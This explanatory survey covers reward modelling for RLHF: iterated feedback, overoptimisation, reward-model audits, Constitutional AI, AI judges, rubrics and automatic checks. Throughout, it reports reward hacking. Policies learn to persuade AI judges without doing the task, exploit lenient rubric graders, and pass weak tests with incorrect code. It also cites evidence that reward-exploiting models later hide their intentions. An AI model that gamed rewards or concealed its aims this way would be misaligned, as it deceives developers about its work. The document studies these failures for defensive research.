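For *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Anthropic collected new human feedback and retrained its models roughly every week. The researchers trained the best policy they could, had crowd workers compare its responses, and added these comparisons to the old ones before training new reward models and policies. Because reinforcement learning makes responses less varied, they gave the crowd workers several versions of the policy at once.

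To check that the benefit didn't come only from having more data, they trained two 52-billion-parameter policies using about 44,000 comparisons each. The comparisons for one policy came mostly from early models, while those for the other were an even mixture from early models, best-of-n and the updated policies. Crowd workers clearly preferred the policy trained with the mixture. Predicting which response people would choose also became harder as responses improved. The final reward model correctly predicted 74 percent of choices between early responses and 67 percent of choices between the newest.

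In *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025) studied four rounds of collection with a small policy of 410 million parameters. A larger reward model labelled responses to 1,000 prompts in each round. The gap between proxy and gold rewards narrowed with each round, but most methods gained little after the third, and some overoptimization remained after the fourth.

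Training each new reward model on the comparisons from all rounds worked best. Using only the latest round's comparisons was less effective but still much better than stopping after one round. In the first round, the gold reward fell below zero once the policy had moved about 200 nats from its starting point, but in later rounds it was still positive at that distance.

Starting each round from the supervised fine-tuned model was the most reliable choice. When the researchers instead continued from the previous round's policy, it could not recover from earlier overoptimization, and its average gold reward stayed at or below zero in the third and fourth rounds. Prolonged training had left its responses with too little variety for a better reward model to improve them. Developers who plan to continue from the same policy therefore have more reason to stop each round early.

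Wolf and colleagues used the same model to produce the labels and measure success, so their experiment doesn't show whether human raters would have noticed the policy's exploits.

### Checking the policy

A held-out reward model is an easy check for reward hacking, but it tends to score responses too highly if it has the same origins as the reward model used in training. Eisenstein and colleagues found that reward models gave higher scores to responses chosen by a model with the same pretraining than by one with different pretraining. They suggest that Anthropic's comparison of two reward models, which shared their pretraining data, may have understated the amount of reward hacking. They also evaluated their own policies with a separate language model that had not trained on the same comparisons, and found declines that their held-out reward model had missed.

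Average scores can also hide problems, so Wolf and colleagues compared the full distributions of proxy and gold scores. The two distributions moved apart again when the policy went far from its starting point, even in later rounds where the averages were close.

Anthropic's researchers describe a more rigorous check, in which people compare versions of the policy saved at different points in training. Crowd workers who made these comparisons found clear improvement, but not by the amount the reward model predicted. Human checks are slow and expensive. Estimating a preference to within 2 percentage points takes about 2,400 independent comparisons, and detecting rare failures takes even more. If one response in a thousand is dangerous, a random sample of 300 has a 74 percent chance of containing none.

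### Auditing the reward model

Auditors can look for a reward model's biases before a policy exploits them, for example by writing difficult test cases by hand. For a question about American elections, Anthropic's researchers wrote one answer that admitted to not knowing and another that confidently cited a government website but gave the wrong number of electors. Their reward models scored the wrong answer much higher.

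Auditors can also search systematically for the responses a reward model scores highest and lowest. *Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens* (2025) describes an audit of ten public reward models, most of them near the top of RewardBench. The researchers asked a question that invites a very short answer, then scored every token in each model's vocabulary as the response. This search is exhaustive for one-token answers but does not cover longer ones.

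*Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (2026) used the same method to compare reward models built on Meta's Llama with those built on Google's Gemma. The two groups of reward models differed systematically in their values, and the researchers traced the differences to the original language models. The differences persisted when the researchers trained their own reward models on the same preference data. This may help explain why ensembles share errors, since members built on the same language model would inherit the same biases.

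An audit can also help researchers correct a reward model. *RewardExplainer* (2026) generated possible explanations for a reward model's scores on 50 pairs of responses, then kept those that passed tests with altered responses. Six potential biases remained, including preferences for redundant elaboration, prestigious-sounding language and uncertainty expressed in numbers. The researchers used these to create new training data for three reward models. All three improved on two tests of bias and mostly kept their general accuracy. The researchers did not test policies trained with these reward models.

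That distinction matters because correcting one bias can make the policy worse. *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) argues that optimization then shifts to the biases that remain. Suppose good answers have a quality of 1, rambling ones 0 and empty lists −1, but the reward model scores them 1, 3 and 2.5. About one answer in a hundred from the reference model rambles, and nearly all the rest are good. The developer corrects the score for rambling to 0 and trains the policy with a KL coefficient of 0.2:

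| Share of empty lists from the reference model | Average quality without the correction | Average quality with the correction |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | −0.07 | −0.90 |
| 1 in a million | 0.00 | 1.00 |

In the first case, the policy switches from rambling to empty lists, which are worse. In the second, the correction works because lists are too rare for the policy to switch to. The reward model is the same in both cases, so no test of it on a fixed set of responses can distinguish the two cases. *Reward Bias Substitution* proves this for a broad class of tests that includes accuracy, calibration and accuracy adjusted for style. To find out whether a correction works, a developer has to train a policy and look at its responses.

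### Errors that come from the raters

Most of these defences protect against a reward model that mispredicts raters. They do little when most raters prefer a persuasive wrong answer. Every member of an ensemble should learn that preference, so their predictions will agree. Further comparisons from the same raters reduce the reward model's uncertainty, which shrinks the pessimistic penalty and so trains the policy more strongly towards the wrong answer. The chi-squared bound doesn't help either if its "true reward" is the raters' approval.

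Limiting optimization reduces the effects of raters' errors because it restricts every change to the policy, whatever its cause. In the earlier sycophancy example, raising β from 0.1 to 1 would have lowered the share of answers endorsing a false claim from 76 to 34 percent. But the stronger penalty would also have limited improvements that raters judged correctly, and the policy would still have endorsed the false claim more often than before training.

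Audits and human checks can find raters' errors if the auditors judge by something other than the original raters' choices. Anthropic's researchers knew the election answer was wrong because they had planted the mistake. For answers that nobody has prepared, a checker needs some advantage over the raters, such as more time, expert knowledge, an answer key or a rubric listing what a correct answer must contain.

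## AI judges, rubrics and automatic checks

An answer key, a rubric or a language model that compares responses in place of a human rater can supply the reward during training, and can also help people check the finished policy. People judge far fewer responses with these methods, but they still write the principles, criteria or tests that determine which responses score well.

### Constitutional AI

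In *Constitutional AI*, Bai, Kadavath and colleagues (2022) trained an assistant at Anthropic to be harmless without any human labels of harm. They wrote a "constitution" of 16 principles and started with a model trained with RLHF to be helpful, even with harmful requests. When asked for help getting into a neighbour's wifi, for example, it recommended an app. The researchers then prompted the model to criticize its answer under a randomly chosen principle and rewrite it. The new answer called breaking into the wifi an invasion of privacy and advised against it. They repeated the criticism and rewriting four times for each of about 183,000 prompts, then fine-tuned a pretrained model on the rewritten answers and on ordinary helpful ones.

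In the second stage, the fine-tuned model wrote two responses to each prompt, and another language model chose between them. This feedback model's prompt contained the conversation, one principle and the two responses, labelled A and B. One principle was to choose the response that "a wise, ethical, polite and friendly person would more likely say". The researchers mixed 182,831 of these AI comparisons with 135,296 human comparisons for helpfulness, trained one reward model on both, and continued as in ordinary RLHF.

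The feedback model's probabilities for A and B were used as the label, so a comparison could record a 60 percent preference instead of a plain choice. A 60 percent label trains the reward model towards a score gap of about 0.4, and a 99 percent label towards one of about 4.6. When the feedback model reasoned step by step before choosing, it was almost always nearly certain, and the policy learned to give extreme responses. Bai and colleagues got better results by clamping the probabilities to between 40 and 60 percent.

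Crowd workers found the new policy less harmful than policies trained on human labels, at a given level of helpfulness. It also explained its objections, where the earlier policy had often given stock refusals. Some of the improvement may come from a change in criterion, because the human labels came from a period when crowd workers had rewarded evasive answers, while the crowd workers who evaluated the policies were told to prefer an explanation to an evasion. The experiment therefore doesn't show that AI labels are better than human labels collected under the same instructions. A criterion is also easier to change when it is a sentence in a prompt. When overtrained policies became too harsh, or told people they were "valid, valued, and cared for" whatever they had asked, the researchers rewrote some principles, which seemed to help.

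People still wrote the principles and about 42,000 of the prompts meant to provoke harmful answers. They also wrote all the prompts for the helpfulness comparisons and chose between the responses, and they made more than 18,000 comparisons to evaluate the policies.

### How closely AI judges agree with people

*Reliability without Validity* (Norman, Rivera and Hughes, 2026) tested 21 language models as judges. The benchmark MT-Bench has 2,391 comparisons by human experts, and JudgeBench has 350 pairs in which one response is objectively correct. The last column of the table shows how often a judge chose the response in its favoured position, first or second, when it was shown every MT-Bench pair in both orders. An unbiased judge would score 50 percent.

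| Judge | Release | Agreement with people | Agreement with the correct answer | Choices of favoured position |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 2024 | 83.2% | 66.7% | 54.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 2025 | 82.5% | 80.4% | 62.5% |
| GPT-5.4 | 2026 | 83.6% | 81.2% | 58.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 2026 | 84.8% | 95.6% | 50.4% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 2026 | 84.9% | 96.4% | 53.8% |

The best AI judges of 2026 are far better than GPT-4o at finding the correct answer but hardly better at predicting which answer people choose. Disagreement among people probably explains much of the difference.

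The figures for agreement with people leave out pairs that the experts called a tie. On MT-Bench, Norman and colleagues also report a Cohen's kappa of only 0.38 to 0.51, where 0 means chance agreement and 1 means perfect agreement. They attribute the gap between kappa and the agreement figures to chance, but the excluded ties probably account for much of it. If a judge and the experts each chose the two responses equally often, 85 percent agreement would give a kappa of 0.70. In *Judging the Judges*, Soumik (2026) counted ties on a sample from the same benchmark and found that the best of five somewhat older judges agreed with people 71 percent of the time.

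An AI judge can be very consistent and still biased. Gemini 2.5 Flash gave nearly the same verdicts when it judged the same pairs again, but it chose the answer in its favoured position five times out of eight. Developers can cancel this bias by having the judge compare each pair twice, with the order of the answers reversed the second time, though this doubles the number of judgments needed.

Biases towards style are harder to cancel. Soumik gave five AI judges pairs of texts with identical content, one in plain prose and one with headings and bullet points. On 30 of these pairs, two people chose the formatted version 57 percent of the time on average, while four of the judges chose it between 73 and 97 percent of the time. The sample is small, but a policy trained on such a judge would be rewarded for adding bullet points.

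Findings differ on whether AI judges favour longer answers. Norman and colleagues found almost no correlation between length and verdict for any judge. Soumik found that three judges, including Gemini 2.5 Flash, favoured answers padded to nearly three times their length, while Claude Sonnet 4 slightly favoured the shorter ones. Soumik's comparison is the better guide to what a policy could exploit, because it separates length from content and a policy can learn to pad.

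AI judges can also favour answers from their own model family. *A CaLLM Judge is a Better Judge* (2026) describes this bias as overconfidence in those answers, and corrects the judge's probabilities for many groups of answers at once. Any such correction needs known preferences to calibrate against, so human comparisons still have a use when an AI model does the judging.

### Reward models that reason in writing

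A generative reward model writes out an assessment before giving a score, whereas an ordinary reward model outputs only a number. *Inference-Time Scaling for Generalist Reward Modeling* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2025), from DeepSeek and Tsinghua University, describes a model that writes principles suited to the prompt, critiques each response against them, and gives each a mark from 1 to 10. Because the model's assessments vary, a developer can sample several and add up the marks for each response. Eight assessments give totals from 8 to 80, which can separate responses that a single assessment would mark equally.

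On a set of difficult chat comparisons, Google's Gemma 2 chose the right response 59.1 percent of the time without principles, 64.0 percent with principles it wrote itself, and 68.0 percent with principles written by GPT-4o. The researchers kept only the GPT-4o principles that had led GPT-4o to the right verdict, so the last figure shows that useful principles exist, but not that a model can reliably find them.

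Reinforcement learning trains this judge too. The judge receives a reward of 1 if it gives the highest score to the response that a preference dataset lists as best, and −1 otherwise. The dataset's comparisons thus teach the judge how to reason, and the judge's scores can then train the policy.

Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, tested whether written reasoning makes a judge harder to exploit. They followed the design of Gao and colleagues' overoptimization experiments, with OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b as the gold judge. It scored responses from 0 to 9, and they trained smaller judges on its scores, some of which reasoned before scoring. On held-out responses, the two kinds of judge agreed with the gold judge about equally well. When policies were trained with judges that didn't reason, the training score rose while the gold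 score eventually fell. With reasoning judges, the gold score kept rising to a very high level.

But when the researchers read the responses, they found that the policies had learned a systematic way to persuade judges without doing what the user asked. The method worked on the gold judge, even though that judge's instructions prohibited such attempts, and on GPT-4.1, which was not used in training. One policy, based on an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, beat Gemini 2.0 Flash about 90 percent of the time in a creative writing test judged by GPT-4.1. A rising gold score is therefore weak evidence of quality when the gold judge is a language model that the policy can fool.

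### Rubrics

A rubric replaces one overall verdict with a list of smaller questions about a response to a particular prompt. Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Rubrics as Rewards*, divide the criteria into essential ones, with a weight of 1.0, important ones (0.7), optional ones (0.3) and pitfalls to avoid (0.9). A judge decides whether the response meets each criterion, and the reward is the weight of the criteria it meets divided by the total weight:

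reward = sum of (weight × 1 if met, 0 if not) / sum of weights

Suppose a user asks how to warm a bottle of breast milk. The rubric requires the answer to recommend standing the bottle in warm water (1.0) and testing the temperature before feeding (0.7), mention how long warmed milk keeps (0.3), and avoid recommending a microwave (0.9). The weights, shown in parentheses, total 2.9.

| Answer | Warm water | Test temperature | How long it keeps | No microwave | Reward |
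|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short and correct | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | 0.90 |
| Long, and wrongly says leftovers can be refrozen | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | 1.00 |
| Vague ("mind the temperature"), strict judge | Yes | No | No | Yes | 0.66 |
| The same vague answer, lenient judge | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | 0.90 |

The long answer gets full marks because no criterion covers refreezing. Adding refreezing as a pitfall would lower that answer's reward to 0.76 and raise the short answer's to 0.92, but the rubric's author would have had to foresee the mistake. The vague answer benefits from a mistake by the judge instead. If the judge accepts a general warning as an instruction to test the milk, the policy has no reason to learn to give that instruction.

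People can write the criteria themselves, or they can write reference answers and have a model derive the criteria from them. Gunjal and colleagues compared the two approaches on HealthBench, a medical test with criteria written by physicians. They showed the judge the whole rubric and had it give one overall score, which had worked better than adding up the weights of individual criteria.

| Basis of the training reward | HealthBench score |
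|---|---|
| Overall mark, no rubric | 23.9% |
| Overall mark, with a reference answer | 31.7% |
| Rubric by a model, no reference answer | 32.0% |
| Rubric by a model, with a reference answer | 35.9% |
| Rubric by people | 34.8% |

A good reference answer seems to have helped about as much as criteria written by people. In the main experiments, however, GPT-4o-mini both supplied the training rewards and judged the results, so some of the gain may have come from learning to produce answers that GPT-4o-mini scores highly.

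*Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues, 2026) gives good reason to suspect this. The researchers trained policies with rewards from GPT-4o-mini and had three stronger judges mark the same responses. Early in training on medical questions, all three judges agreed that the responses failed 39 percent of the criteria for which the policy had just begun to get credit. By the end, the figure was 65 percent. Often a criterion required two things and GPT-4o-mini gave credit for a response that did only one. When gpt-oss-120b supplied the reward, the figure stayed between 15 and 21 percent.

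A measure based on the policy's own probabilities indicated when to stop training, which the training reward did not. The researchers had the policy write answers when given the rubric, then measured the probability it assigned to those answers without the rubric. In training with the weak judge, this measure stopped improving within 100 steps of the point where the stronger judges' scores peaked.

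A better judge did not fix gaps in the rubrics. Mahmoud and colleagues compared the medical policy trained with gpt-oss-120b against the original model. The three judges preferred the trained policy on 85.8 percent of prompts when they had the rubric, but preferred the original on 78.4 percent when they didn't. On a seven-point scale, the trained policy's answers scored about one point higher than the original's for completeness, but almost three points lower for conciseness and 0.85 lower for factual correctness. About 90 percent of the rubrics' weight rewarded including something, and less than 9 percent rewarded accuracy or leaving something out. This imbalance is a plausible cause, but the researchers did not test it by changing the weights. The final comparison also had no human judges.

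*Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) models a judge's score as the sum of true quality, bias and noise. In this model, reward hacking is a rise in the bias term during training. A developer can check for this rise by having a stronger judge from another model family score the policy's responses at intervals. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) does this every 20 training steps.

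### Automatic checks

For some tasks, a program can check whether a response is correct. It compares the final answer to a mathematics problem with the known answer, or runs code against tests, and typically gives a reward of 1 for success and 0 for failure. People or models still supply the problems, answers and tests, but they don't judge the responses. Because the reward doesn't depend on tone or style, it avoids the errors of raters who favour whatever reads well.

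Few tasks can be checked automatically, however. No program can check whether a story about a bear is moving, and the quality of medical advice depends on accuracy, completeness and safety together.

A check can also measure too little. Suppose a program should find the median of a list, but every test uses a list that is already sorted. Code that returns the middle item without sorting passes every test, but it returns 1 for the list 9, 1, 5, where the median is 5. Training rewards this code as much as a correct program. In mathematics, a sound proof and a lucky guess earn the same reward if they end in the same number. Wang and colleagues, in their 2026 survey of reward hacking, warn that this encourages models to guess and then make up the reasoning. They also report recent evidence that models that learn to exploit one flawed reward can later behave badly in other tasks, for example by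 hiding their intentions, and that this behavior can persist after safety training.

Better results after training don't prove that a check was sound. Mahmoud and colleagues cite 2025 work in which models improved substantially despite spurious reward signals.

### Where human comparisons remain

Combining these rewards can make up for the weaknesses of each. *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026), a survey, describes an experiment that got better results by using automatic checks for problems with definite answers and rubrics for open-ended questions than by using either alone. Another experiment used rubrics to penalize bad reasoning steps in mathematics that a check of the final answer would have missed.

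It is harder to establish how companies combine rewards in their products. Liu, Yu and colleagues, most of them at Meta, wrote in March 2026 that human or AI feedback was still the main source of reward where nobody can check the answer directly, but they were describing the field, not Meta's own models. In 2022, Anthropic had people judge helpfulness and a model judge harm, which may have changed since. OpenAI's posts on the 2025 GPT-4o update don't specify how much weight users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings had among its rewards. DeepSeek's paper on written judgments describes a research model rather than how the company trained a product.

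Outsiders can't calculate how much of a current chatbot's reward comes from human comparisons, because, as Lambert found, even open models lack a full public record of their human preference data. Leading companies were still hiring human specialists in 2025, but those specialists could have been comparing responses, writing rubrics and reference answers, or testing finished models.

The case for keeping some human judgments is strongest when the goal is people's approval. When an AI judge ranks one story above another, it is predicting which one readers would like, and a developer can test that prediction only by asking readers.
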